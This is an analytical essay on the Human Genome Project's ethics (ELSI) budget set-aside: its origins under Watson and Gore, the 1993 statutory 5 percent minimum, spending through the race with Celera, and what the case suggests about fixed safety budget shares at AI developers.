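# The Human Genome Project's Ethics Budget, the Race with Celera, and Fixed Shares for AI Safety

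## The Human Genome Project, Celera and the ethics budget

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was a public effort to map and sequence human DNA. It ran from October 1990 to April 2003 in laboratories in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and China. From 1998 it had a commercial rival, Celera Genomics, whose founders said they could do the job sooner and for about a tenth of the money. The two US agencies in charge of the public project reserved between 3 and 5 percent of their genome budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

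A genome is all of an organism's DNA. DNA carries information in the order of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means working out that order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Francis Collins directed the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *The Human Genome Project*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Collins (1998) compared the genome to a stack of printed books as high as the Washington Monument.

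No machine of the 1990s could read a whole human genome from end to end. Laboratories broke copies of the DNA at random into short fragments, read each fragment by machine, and used software to find the overlaps and join the fragments. Biologists call this shotgun sequencing. The first assembly, or draft, always has gaps and mistakes, and correcting these, known as finishing, was slow, skilled work. The difference between a draft and a finished sequence became important once the project had a rival in Celera.

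The US Department of Energy (DOE), which wanted to understand how radiation affects human biology, was the first to push for the project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, the DOE's 1986 plan alarmed biomedical researchers, whose work NIH had traditionally funded, and in 1987 the head of NIH brought that agency into the project. The two agencies agreed to start officially in October 1990 and expected to finish in 2005. James Watson, co-discoverer of the double helix, led the NIH side until Collins took over in 1993. NIH mostly paid universities for the work, while DOE set up centres at its own national laboratories. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and the government's Medical Research Council funded the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which sequenced nearly a third of the genome.

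The $3 billion often given as the project's cost was the projected US total for a wide programme. Sequencing human DNA accounted for only a small fraction of it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page. The rest included spending on the genomes of yeast, worms and mice, new laboratory technology, computing, and ELSI research.

### Why people feared genetic information

Some of the fear came from the history of eugenics, an early twentieth-century movement that tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. According to a 2022 review, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, eugenics supplied the rationale for state-sponsored mass sterilisation in America and inspired the Holocaust in Europe. Given this history, the project's planners could hardly treat a complete catalogue of human genes as a purely technical product. Parents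 might use it to decide which children to have, and carriers of a genetic disorder might be stigmatised.

Other worries were more everyday and particular to the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer or buy it privately. An insurer who learned that an applicant carried a gene for a serious disease would have reason to refuse cover, and an employer would have reason not to hire them. The scientists on both sides of the later sequencing race took this seriously. Craig Venter, the geneticist who led Celera, told Congress that fear of losing insurance or a job was already keeping people from seeking medical help. A 1996 law had stopped group health plans from discriminating on genetic information, as Venter (2001) pointed out in *Statement of J. Craig Venter, PhD, President, Celera Genomics*, but it did not protect people who bought insurance on their own.

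Another concern was that tests would arrive without treatments. Once researchers have found the gene behind a disease, they can usually devise a test fairly soon, but a treatment may take decades or never come. The standard example in the 1990s was Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the brain. A test could show that a healthy person would develop the disease, but doctors could not stop it. The gap was still wide twenty years after the draft human sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers by then knew the genetic basis of 4,377 single-gene disorders, while the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics listed only 59 genes for which a strong risk of disease came with an established intervention.

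### The race with Celera

By the spring of 1998 the HGP was halfway through its planned fifteen years. Its leaders had chosen to map the genome before sequencing it. A genome map records the positions of known landmarks along the chromosomes, and good maps make it much easier to tell where a fragment of DNA belongs. The maps were largely done, but the project had spent about $1.8 billion and sequenced only about 3 percent of the genome, and some doubted it could finish by 2005.

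On 9 May 1998 Venter, then head of a non-profit laboratory called The Institute for Genomic Research, announced a new company with Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the leading sequencing machines. The company planned to substantially complete the human genome sequence in three years. *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), an article in the DOE newsletter Human Genome News, put the cost at $300 million. Politicians compared this with the government's $3 billion, which made the company look better because the larger figure covered much besides human sequencing. The company also planned to use DNA libraries that the public project had paid for.

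The public laboratories first cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece sat on the chromosomes, and then shotgun-sequenced the pieces one at a time, as Collins explained in the *White House Press Briefing* (2000). Celera skipped the mapping step, shredding the entire genome at once and using a supercomputer to reassemble it. This was quicker but riskier, because human DNA is full of repeated passages that software can easily misplace.

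The company planned to sell information. In June 1998 Venter told the House subcommittee that it would release its sequence data at least every three months, charge a connection fee for online access, and market the full database to drug and biotechnology companies. He said it would also seek patents on 100 to 300 medically promising targets (U.S. House Committee on Science, *The Human Genome Project*, hearing record, 1998). At the same hearing, Collins objected that publicly funded laboratories released their data within 24 hours, and he passed on a concern that business pressures might weaken the company's commitment to releasing its data.

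That concern proved fair. Two years later Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, compared Celera to Lexis-Nexis and Bloomberg and named five large drug companies as subscribers. Subscribers could see Celera's human data, while everyone else would have to wait until the sequence was complete to get it free. This was much less open than releasing data every three months. Celera had also filed 6,500 provisional patent applications, which are placeholders that lapse unless a full application follows within a year. Venter said the company still meant to pursue only 100 to 300 genes.

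The announcement put the public project's budget in question. Ken Calvert, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the private venture would make the federal programme redundant, and Tim Roemer, the senior Democrat, raised the possibility that Congress would scale it back based on the venture's promise. Collins replied that the two efforts "should not be seen as engaged in a race". The public side sped up anyway. The Wellcome Trust more than doubled its funding of the Sanger Centre, and in October 1998 NIH and DOE published new five-year goals. The finished sequence was now due in 2003, and an intermediate "working draft" by December 2001. To meet these dates, laboratories would produce rough sequence for most of the genome and clean it up afterwards, instead of completing each piece before moving to the next.

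Five months later they brought the draft's target date forward again, to the spring of 2000. NHGRI awarded $81.6 million in new grants to three American centres, and the Wellcome Trust made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next twelve months.

| Plan | Working draft due | Finished sequence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | none planned | 2005 |
| October 1998 | December 2001 | end of 2003 |
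| March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | announced June 2000 | announced April 2003 |

The project probably moved up its timetable both because sequencing had become cheaper and because it was competing with Celera. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* gave the official explanation, that the pilot projects had gone well and had brought costs down to 20 or 30 cents a base. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* described private competitors "nipping at its heels". Cheaper sequencing made the earlier date possible, and researchers hunting for disease genes could use a rough draft, but it is hard to believe that the project would have changed its timetable twice in six months without a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scientists who played down the race in public while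 worrying that they would lose their funding and that the sequence would become private property. Salon's *The great gene race* (2000), a journalist's account, reports that project scientists agreed at a meeting in December 1998 that they had to compete with Celera or face humiliation.

Celera tried its method on the fruit fly first and began sequencing human DNA in September 1999. In 1998 Collins had told a congressional subcommittee that the private sequence would probably contain tens of thousands of gaps. In April 2000 Venter made a similar complaint about the public project to the same subcommittee. He warned that the project might be sacrificing quality for credit and described its data as an unordered collection of more than 500,000 fragments. Venter was not a neutral judge, but the public project had chosen to release a rougher version first.

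Ari Patrinos, who ran DOE's side of the project, brokered a truce between the two sides. Collins and Venter met at Patrinos's house on 7 May 2000, over beer and pizza, and three more meetings followed. On 26 June 2000 they stood beside President Clinton at the White House, with the British prime minister, Tony Blair, joining by satellite, and announced together that they had sequenced the human genome, though neither side had a complete sequence. The HGP had missed its target of a draft covering 90 percent of the genome, and Celera's claim of 99 percent coverage drew on the public data.

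The truce ended before publication, when a plan to publish together in *Science* failed over the terms on which Celera would release its data. The HGP's paper came out in *Nature* on 15 February 2001, a day before Celera's in *Science*. Scientists kept arguing about whether Celera's method would have worked alone, because the company had relied heavily on the public maps and sequence. Celera left the remaining gaps to the public laboratories, since the gaps were unlikely to contain genes and it had little commercial reason to fill them. By April 2003 the laboratories had reduced about 150,000 gaps to fewer than 400, and the HGP declared its work complete.

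### The ethics set-aside

Watson had promised money for ethics in 1988, before the project formally began, and both agencies kept an ELSI programme throughout the race. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) calls the HGP the first large scientific undertaking to dedicate part of its budget to this kind of research. Money reserved in advance for one purpose is a set-aside. This one was also a fixed share, meaning that the agencies defined it as a percentage of a total, called the base, so that it would grow and shrink with that total. The base was each agency's own genome budget, which did not include Celera's spending. The joint advisory group on ELSI chose four priorities: fair use of genetic information by insurers and employers, privacy, the quality of genetic tests and access to them, and education. The set-aside governed only spending. It was not a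 gate, which is a rule that halts work or a release until someone has met a condition, so sequencing did not have to wait for ELSI studies.

### Three separate questions

Even before the race was fully over, people were asking whether it had harmed the project's ethics work. On the day of the White House announcement, the geneticist Paul Billings told Salon that on protections for the public "the genome project is a failure". The bioethicist Arthur Caplan listed what was missing, including a national law against genetic discrimination and a privacy statute. These gaps were real, but passing such laws was Congress's job. We cannot tell from their absence in June 2000 whether NIH and DOE had cut the ELSI budget to buy sequencing machines, or whether any laboratory had skimped on protections for the people whose DNA it used. Billings and Caplan were judging the results, which could have been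 poor even if the agencies had spent every promised dollar.

A separate question is whether the agencies kept reserving the promised percentage for ethics once they were competing with Celera. A fixed percentage can stop an official from moving ethics money to something more urgent, but it doesn't protect the ethics budget if Congress cuts the whole programme, as some people feared it would in 1998.

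Apart from funding ELSI grants, the HGP had its own ethical rules on DNA donors' consent and the public release of data. Under deadline pressure, the project could have relaxed those rules while still issuing the grants on time, or followed the rules while the grants fell behind.

Even if the ethics budget worked well for the genome project, that would not settle whether a fixed share for safety would work in artificial intelligence. The idea is an obvious one to borrow, because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are also racing one another. But the genome share was adopted by government agencies that relied on annual funding from Congress, and it never applied to Celera, which more closely resembles an AI developer. The research also had a different purpose. ELSI researchers mostly studied what society would do with genetic knowledge, whereas much of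 the safety work at an AI company is on the model itself, and its findings can be a reason to delay a product.

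## How the ethics share was set and written into law

The ethics share began at a press conference in October 1988. James Watson, who had taken charge of NIH's new genome office on 1 October, said in answer to a reporter's question that the office would spend part of its money on the ethical and social effects of genetics. He had not discussed the idea with anyone else at NIH. Robert Cook-Deegan (1994) reports in *A New Social Contract* that Watson had roughly 3 percent in mind. Watson recalled the same figure in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, saying that he had announced it "without thinking" and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

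According to Eric Juengst's *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996), the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised by the share and as sceptical of it as most biomedical researchers were, although many people later assumed that Congress had imposed it. Juengst, a philosopher who ran the ELSI branch at NIH in the early 1990s, writes that two official planning studies had already discussed the ethical problems, but that no one had suggested the project itself should pay for work on them. That last claim is slightly too strong, because Cook-Deegan reports that Charles DeLisi, who launched DOE's genome plans, met a bioethicist in 1987 to discuss funding such work. DeLisi left the department before anything came of it.

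### Gore and the DOE share

DOE had no ethics money until Senator Al Gore asked about it on 9 November 1989, while chairing the first Senate hearing specifically on the social implications of the genome project. Watson included the NIH ethics programme in his opening statement. Robert Wood, who ran DOE's biological research office, spoke next. Gore interrupted to ask whether DOE had made a similar commitment, and Wood said that NIH would deal with the ethical and legal issues. Gore replied that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously", according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, and asked for "a comparable commitment of money". He also warned that the subject would come up at future hearings.

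A month later the head of DOE's genome programme was still unsure whether the department would pay for ethics research directly. Watson told him, "If you don't, Congress will chop your head off." The directors of the genome programmes at DOE's own laboratories agreed with Watson. The department then committed 3 percent of its genome research funding and became joint sponsor of the ELSI Working Group, which until then had advised only NIH. Juengst says DOE was "embarrassed" into it. The threat of more hearings was enough without Gore even proposing a law, probably because DOE needed Congress to approve its genome budget every year.

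### From 3 to 5 percent at NIH

NIH wrote Watson's promise into the first five-year plan for the Human Genome Project, under which the share would start at 3 percent and reach 5 percent within three years. According to Juengst, these were percentages of the NIH genome centre's grant budget. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* puts the rise to 5 percent in 1991, while Watson told Congress it had happened in 1992. Both dates may refer to the same increase, since fiscal year 1992 began in October 1991.

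Watson had to defend the plan to his colleagues at a briefing for the directors of the NIH institutes in June 1990. A senior official asked why he wanted to spend money "subsidizing the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the cat was already out of the bag, meaning that the public was already worried, regardless of whether NIH funded ethicists. "But why inflate the cat?" the official asked. "Why put the cat on TV?" The official had a point, because a well-funded programme that looked for dangers in genetics, and in no other branch of medicine, could easily convince people that genetics was unusually dangerous.

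David Obey, a member of the House subcommittee that funded NIH, told Watson it might be best to delay genome research until the law gave genetic information better protection. Obey then had the committee instruct NIH, in its report on the 1991 budget, to develop policy options against the misuse of genetic tests. Such instructions do not have the force of law, but agencies usually follow them. At this stage Congress told NIH what the ethics money was for but still let the agency decide the amount.

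### The 1993 Act

In June 1993 the U.S. Congress made the NIH share a legal minimum in the NIH Revitalization Act, *Public Law 103-43* (1993). Section 1521 lists six activities for the National Center for Human Genome Research, as NHGRI was then called. The last is "reviewing and funding proposals to address the ethical and legal issues" that the genome project raised. The section requires that in each fiscal year "the Director of the Center shall make available not less than 5 percent" for this activity.

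Under the Act, the base is the money that Congress appropriates for the ethics work and five other activities: planning, research grants, training programmes, international coordination and communication with the public. This is wider than the base in the five-year plan, which included only grants. If the centre had $100 million for all six activities, of which $70 million was for grants, five percent would be $5 million under the Act but only $3.5 million under the plan.

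Congress was less precise about how the money should be spent. Spending counts if it goes to reviewing or funding proposals on ethical and legal issues, including legal issues about patents. Section 1521 does not use the word "social" or oblige anyone to act on the research. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who both served as directors in the ELSI programme, quote a more ambitious purpose. They say the Act imposes a duty to anticipate the project's impact and work out what protections people would need, but section 1521 contains no such duty.

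The director could spend less than 5 percent on ethics in a given year only by certifying to a House committee and a Senate committee that too few ethics proposals had met NIH's usual requirements, which include peer review. When Celera appeared five years later, the director could not legally have cut the share below 5 percent on the grounds that sequencing had become more urgent.

The director could spend more than 5 percent, but only Congress could lower the minimum. Congress also set the size of the base each year. The section has no penalty for falling short and does not require the centre to publish what it spent. It does not cover DOE, so DOE could have changed its 3 percent without a new law.

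| Commitment | Share | Base | Who could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson's announcement, October 1988 | about 3 percent | NIH's genome funds | Watson or his superiors |
| DOE's commitment, after November 1989 | 3 percent | DOE's genome research funds | DOE |
| First five-year plan | 3 percent, rising to 5 | the NIH genome centre's grant money | NIH |
| NIH Revitalization Act, June 1993 | at least 5 percent | appropriations for the centre's six listed activities | Congress |

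The 5 percent minimum remained in law after the project ended. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, has the same rule, with "Institute" in place of "Center".

### Why Watson did it

People who worked with Watson on the programme tended to think he meant it. Cook-Deegan, who served on the ELSI Working Group, says Watson had long held similar views. In the early 1970s, when most scientists saw national ethics commissions as an intrusion, Watson was almost alone in supporting one. He told a House committee that what to do about human cloning was "a decision not for scientists at all". According to Kathi Hanna's *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (1995), he also wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the genome project, to join the Working Group. That choice suggests Watson did not want a tame committee.

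Hanna, a health policy consultant, also reports a more defensive explanation, that Watson moved early to keep Congress from holding up the science with heavy-handed rules. Watson had some reason to worry. In 1987 an adviser to Senator Orrin Hatch, who feared that genome research would lead to more abortions, had let NIH know that its plans would be in trouble unless it explicitly addressed ethics. In June 1988 Senator Barbara Mikulski complained privately that "go-go" science would outrun sensible policy. But Cook-Deegan, who was involved in some of these conversations, thinks they had little influence on NIH's planning before late 1989, so they are weak evidence of what Watson was thinking in October 1988.

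Watson's own essays are better evidence. Tom Shakespeare (2001) reviewed them with some hostility in *No hope of reality modifying brilliance*. Watson had come to regret the moratorium that biologists placed on some genetic engineering in the 1970s, and he thought scientists should never delay clearly useful experiments because of dangers that nobody could quantify. An ethics programme that studied the consequences of genetics without delaying any sequencing would have suited him. He also had a more personal worry, because he ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which had once housed the Eugenics Record Office, and he expected critics of the genome project to bring this up.

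The least flattering explanation is that the share was an "unavoidable political tax", which Watson shrewdly accepted so that he could get on with the science. Hanna heard the phrase from Juengst, who was describing how suspicious observers saw the programme. Some opponents of the project thought NIH was buying off its critics. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not ask NIH for money, to keep its independence. Cook-Deegan replies that this would have been a risky ploy, since Watson was paying social scientists to look for problems. That is a fair point, but the risk was limited because, as Juengst concedes, the programme would not fund studies of whether the genome project was a good use of public money.

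One remark, if Watson made it, counts heavily against the idea that he was sincere. The Center for Genetics and Society's *James Watson's Legacy* quotes it from *The Clone Age*, a book by Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the Working Group and resigned in protest. In her account, Watson told a meeting that he "wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done", that if the group did do something, he wanted it to get it wrong, and that he wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to lead it. This sounds like a joke, and Watson was known for incautious remarks. It also doesn't fit the choice of the group's first chair, Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who had lost her mother to Huntington's disease and had spent a decade organising the search for the gene.

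In later life, Watson was scathing about the results. PLOS's *James Watson on Genetic Losers* (2014) quotes him as suspecting that all the ELSI programmes together had "yielded nothing of value". He complained that the researchers discussed minor things and ignored what he called the major issue, what to do about "people with mad genes". Most bioethicists would have recoiled from that phrasing, but his disappointment suggests that he had wanted more than a talking shop.

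Watson probably acted from both conviction and self-interest. The two did not conflict much here because, as Juengst explains, the public would be more willing to accept genetic research if the project helped bring about policies that protected people from the misuse of genetic information.

### Why 5 percent?

None of these accounts contains an estimate of which studies the country needed, what they would cost and what percentage of the genome budget that came to. Watson's essays come closest to giving a reason. In Shakespeare's summary of them, people would have seen less than 3 percent as tokenism, and researchers might not have used a larger sum wisely. The first point is about appearances, but how much money a small field could absorb was a real difficulty at the time. NIH's first call for proposals, in March 1989, consisted of five very broad questions, and many applicants offered to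 hold a conference on all of them. The official temporarily in charge of the grants said, "We have very little experience in the area."

A shortage of good proposals would explain why NIH started with a low share and raised it over several years, and why Congress wrote the exemption into the 1993 Act. It does not explain why the increase stopped at 5 percent. NIH had already reached that figure when Congress set the minimum, so legislators may have just adopted it.

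Watson thought the share might rise above 5 percent. Hanna, citing a 1991 House hearing, reports that he suggested it could reach 10 percent by 1996. Cook-Deegan quotes him as saying at the hearings on the 1993 budget that he would not be surprised by 10 percent in five years. Watson does not say in either account what the extra money would pay for.

Many genome scientists thought that even 3 percent was too much. Boyer and McEwen recall complaints that the programme diverted limited funds from basic science and amounted to welfare for bioethicists. Another objection was that the money might harm bioethics. Eric Lander, one of the project's leading scientists, said the genome project was more likely to distort research in bioethics than in molecular biology. Cook-Deegan saw some of this happen. With little funding available for other subjects, many bioethics centres took up genetics. "Where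 cash went, ethics followed," he writes. Working out the right share would have required asking whether genetics deserved so much of the field's attention, but Juengst says this question was never high on the programme's agenda.

The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the Working Group in 1996, was at the other extreme. He called it absurd to spend 95 percent on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" He also called the growing gap between tests and treatments a "time-bomb". That gap is a good reason to want more research on the consequences of testing, but an agency can't use it to decide whether to ask for 10 percent or 50.

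## What the share came to, year by year

Both NHGRI and DOE kept spending close to the promised percentage on ethics after Celera appeared. NHGRI spent 4.8 percent of its genome project budget on ethics in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, and 4.7 percent in 1999. The dollar amount rose from $7.0 million to $10.6 million over those years because the project's budget was growing fast. DOE had promised 3 percent and spent between 2.9 and 3.0 percent in each of these years.

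The US government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Venter announced the new company in May 1998, more than halfway through FY1998. FY1999 was the first full year of the race, and the joint announcement at the White House came in FY2000.

The ethics spending figures in the table below come from two official reviews. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000) covers both agencies up to FY1999, and the ELSI Research Advisors' *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) covers NHGRI from FY2000. NHGRI's budget figures come from its *Funding History*, and DOE's come from a project archive at the department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

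| Fiscal year | NHGRI ethics ($m) | NHGRI genome project ($m) | NHGRI share (%) | DOE ethics ($m) | DOE genome project ($m) | DOE share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5 | 59.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 27.2 | 0 |
| 1991 | 3.9 | 87.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| 1992 | 5.1 | 104.8 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 59.4 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.3 | 106.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.1 | 107.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 63.3 | 3.0 |
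| 1995 | 5.3 | 113.9 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 68.7 | 3.1 |
| 1996 | 6.2 | 127.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 73.9 | 2.7 |
| 1997 | 7.0 | 145.2 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 77.9 | 3.0 |
| 1998 | 8.3 | 171.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 85.5 | 2.9 |
| 1999 | 10.6 | 226.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 89.9 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 13.3 | 271.0 | 4.9 | – | 88.9 | – |
| 2001 | 15.0 | 308.3 | 4.9 | – | 86.4 | – |
| 2002 | 16.8 | 345.2 | 4.9 | – | 90.1 | – |
| 2003 | 18.0 | 372.8 | 4.8 | – | 64.2 | – |

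The DOE entries after FY1999 are blank because the 2000 review's figures end there. The review gives two totals for DOE's ethics spending through FY1999, $18.2 million in the text and $18.5 million in a table, but the difference is too small to matter here. NHGRI's ethics spending over the fourteen years totaled about $121 million, more than half of it in the last four years.

NHGRI took two years to reach the promised level. It spent only 2.5 percent on ethics in FY1990, below the planned starting share of 3 percent, then 4.5 percent in FY1991 and 4.9 percent in FY1992. Ethics spending then stayed between $5.1 million and $5.3 million for three years because the genome project's budget was barely growing. The 1993 Act, which made 5 percent a legal minimum, came in the middle of this period and had no visible effect on the amounts. Ethics spending fell slightly in FY1994, the first full year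 under the Act.

The ethics share was most at risk in FY1999, when the genome project's budget rose by 32 percent and the budget line for research centres, which included the big sequencing laboratories, almost doubled, from $71.5 million to $138.8 million. Ethics spending rose by 28 percent, so its share dipped. The dip is too big to be a rounding error, but it probably reflects delay more than a decision to favour sequencing. When NHGRI wanted ethics proposals on a particular subject, it took about a year to get from approving the idea to funding the grants, according to the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group. The share also recovered in FY2000, when the laboratories were rushing to finish the draft. It should have stayed low or fallen further that year if NHGRI had been taking money from ethics to pay for sequencing.

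### Five percent of what?

None of the shares from FY1994 onwards quite reaches 5 percent. Whether NHGRI broke its promise depends on which budget the 5 percent is measured against, and official documents describe that budget differently. The 2000 review calls it NHGRI's "annual HGP research budget", while the ELSI Research Advisors refer to 5 percent of "the HGP budget", which would include the cost of running the institute. *Proposed Fiscal Year 2001 Budgets for Social and Behavioral Science Research* (2000), a newsletter from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, which lobbies for research funding, uses "annual extramural research budget", which covers research the agency pays outside institutions to do but not research by its own staff. The ELSI Assessment Panel (2008), which reviewed the programme for NHGRI, also used the extramural research budget.

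The choice of base changes how far ethics spending fell short of 5 percent in the FY1999 accounts. NHGRI spent $219.9 million that year on grants, training and contracts at outside institutions. Five percent of that is $11.0 million, and ethics received $10.6 million, about $0.4 million less. Adding $6.9 million for administration raises the base to the $226.7 million in the table above and the shortfall to $0.7 million. NHGRI also spent $52.3 million on intramural research. If that counts too, the base is $279.0 million, 5 percent of it is $14.0 million, and the shortfall is $3.4 million. The next table gives the shares on all three bases.

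| Fiscal year | Extramural research only (%) | With administration (%) | With administration and intramural research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 1998 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 1999 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 2001 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2003 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

NHGRI was almost certainly calculating the share from extramural research. Ethics spending was 5.0 percent of extramural research in six years out of seven, which would be a strange coincidence if officials had been aiming at a percentage of something else. NHGRI's *FY 2005 Budget*, for example, puts extramural research in FY2003 at $360.9 million. Five percent of this is $18.05 million, and ethics spending was $18.02 million. NHGRI seems to have treated the legal minimum as a target, and it spent hardly anything beyond it.

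Congress may not have had this base in mind. The 1993 Act counts money for planning and international coordination, and NHGRI's own staff must have done some of that work. On that reading, at least some administrative spending belongs in the base, and NHGRI could have been slightly under the minimum every year. But the Act also lets NHGRI count the cost of reviewing ethics proposals towards the minimum, and the ethics figures up to FY1999 cover only spending on projects. Three programme directors were running the ethics grants by 1999. Their salaries and the cost of the review panels could have made up part of the $0.7 million.

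The lowest figures are a little unfair to NHGRI because they count its intramural research in the total but leave out the work of an office it set up in 1996 to do its own ethics research and advise its laboratory scientists. Still, a critic could truthfully have said in 1999 that less than 4 percent of the institute's money was going to the ethics programme, while NHGRI could say that it was spending about 5 percent.

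The share also depends on what counts as ethics spending. The totals include education projects, online databases, conferences, training and payments to other agencies. The ELSI Research Advisors' percentages for each type of award imply that NHGRI's regular and small research grants on ethics fell from about $9.3 million in FY2000 to $8.4 million in FY2002, while total ethics spending rose from $13.3 million to $16.8 million. These grants were therefore about 2.5 percent of the extramural budget in FY2002. Including the other spending was legitimate, since public education was always one of the programme's aims. But a fixed share doesn't protect any one activity within the programme, and the money for research grants fell even though NHGRI kept the overall share at 5 percent.

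Official reviews also give different figures for FY2003. The ELSI Assessment Panel lists $16.5 million in ethics awards, while the 2005 report lists $18.0 million. Part of the gap may be payments to other agencies, which the 2005 total includes but the panel's list has no line for. The lower figure puts the FY2003 share at 4.6 percent of extramural research.

### A misleading set of figures

The most convenient source for NIH's genome budgets is a table at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which lists both agencies side by side. Its NIH column includes intramural research from FY1994 to FY1998 but not in later years, which creates two false changes in the ethics share. The first is a drop from 5.0 percent in FY1993 to 4.0 percent in FY1994, just after Congress had made 5 percent the minimum. The second is a rise from 3.8 percent in FY1998 to 4.7 percent in FY1999, which could be misread as NHGRI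 responding to Celera by giving ethics priority.

The column also hides the effect of the race on the budget. Its NIH figures rise by only 3 percent between FY1998 and FY1999, from $218.3 million to $225.7 million, but funding for the genome project grew by about a third. The same page gives total spending on ELSI research as "nearly $1 million", which is less than a hundredth of the actual amount.

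### What the set-aside cost the race

The ethics programme was small beside the sequencing effort. In FY1999 it had $10.6 million, while NHGRI's research centres had $138.8 million. Moving all the ethics money to the centres, which the 1993 Act did not allow, would have increased their budget by about 8 percent. Not all of these centres did large-scale sequencing, so the percentage gain for those that did could have been larger. The $10.6 million equals 13 percent of the $81.6 million that NHGRI awarded to three big American sequencing centres in March 1999.

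NHGRI was then quoting a cost of 20 to 30 cents a base. At that price, the year's ethics money would have paid for 35 to 53 million bases, or between 1 and 2 percent of the human genome. It would not have saved much time either. Fifteen months passed between the decision to speed up in March 1999 and the White House announcement. If sequencing had sped up exactly in line with spending, 8 percent more money would have saved about a month, and 13 percent more would have saved less than two months. These estimates are high, since laboratories need time to install machines and train people. A month could matter in a close race, but the two sides negotiated a joint announcement, so the extra money might not have changed the date.

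NHGRI had much larger sources of money for sequencing than the ethics programme. The research centres' budget grew by $67 million in FY1999, more than six times what the ethics programme spent. Most of that came from a $55 million increase in the genome project's budget. Spending on research project grants, the ordinary grants for individual scientists' projects, fell from $84.0 million to $66.4 million. Some of that fall may have come from NHGRI moving a few large sequencing grants into the centres' budget line, since the number of project grants hardly changed, from 157 to 156, while the number of centres rose from 12 to 20. If the fall was real, ordinary genome research lost more to the race than ethics did.

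This makes the survival of the ethics share less impressive. Officials had little reason to take the programme's money, because it could have brought the draft forward by a month or two at most, and taking it would have broken the law and annoyed Congress. They would have been much more tempted to take the money if the share had been 30 percent.

### Who the share left out

The two US agencies together spent $13.2 million on ethics in FY1999, or 4.2 percent of their combined genome budget of $316.6 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's history of the project also describes substantial investment by the Wellcome Trust, but it mentions the 3 to 5 percent set-aside only in connection with the US agencies. The 4.2 percent figure excludes both the Trust's grant to the Sanger Centre and anything it spent on ethics.

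Adding the Trust's $77 million for the year from March 1999 to the US budgets lowers the American ethics money to about 3.4 percent of the total. Adding another $100 million for Celera, a third of its planned three-year budget, lowers it to about 2.7 percent. These figures are rough, since the periods do not match exactly and the Trust or Celera may have paid for some ethics work of their own. But they show how ethics money can remain a fixed share of the agencies' budgets while falling as a share of spending across the whole field. If Celera had grown faster than the public project, that second share would have kept falling even though both agencies kept their promise.

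### Growing budgets

The simplest explanation for the share's survival is that money was plentiful. NIH's total budget rose from $12.8 billion in FY1997 to $15.6 billion in FY1999, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations. The Congressional Research Service's *Research and Development Funding* (2001) reports that 14 percent growth in a single year took it past $20 billion in FY2001. At the height of the race, in FY1999, NHGRI's total budget grew by 28 percent, about twice as fast as NIH's.

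Congress also gave the institute more than the President requested. For FY2000 the request was $275.6 million, slightly less than NHGRI had spent the year before, but Congress raised it to about $335.9 million. For FY2001 Collins asked for $357.7 million in *Fiscal Year 2001 President's Budget Request*, and NHGRI received $382.0 million. If Congress had kept to the FY2000 request and NHGRI had spent the same proportion on ethics, the ethics programme would have had about $11 million that year instead of $13.3 million. The race with Celera probably helped NHGRI win some of the extra money, so it may have increased the ethics budget too.

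When its budget was growing this fast, NHGRI could give ethics 5 percent of each extra dollar without taking money from sequencing. Its genome project budget never fell between FY1990 and FY2003. Growth was slowest in FY1993 and FY1994, at less than 2 percent, well before Celera. We therefore can't tell from NHGRI's accounts whether the share would have survived a race and a shrinking budget at the same time.

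Growth is only part of the explanation. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group found that reviewers consistently gave ethics applications lower scores than other NIH applications. The group blamed this partly on the difficulty of judging work that mixed genetics, law, philosophy and sociology. With those scores, ethics proposals would probably have done badly even in a good year if they had competed for the same money as the rest of genome research. The reserved budget meant that they mostly competed with one another.

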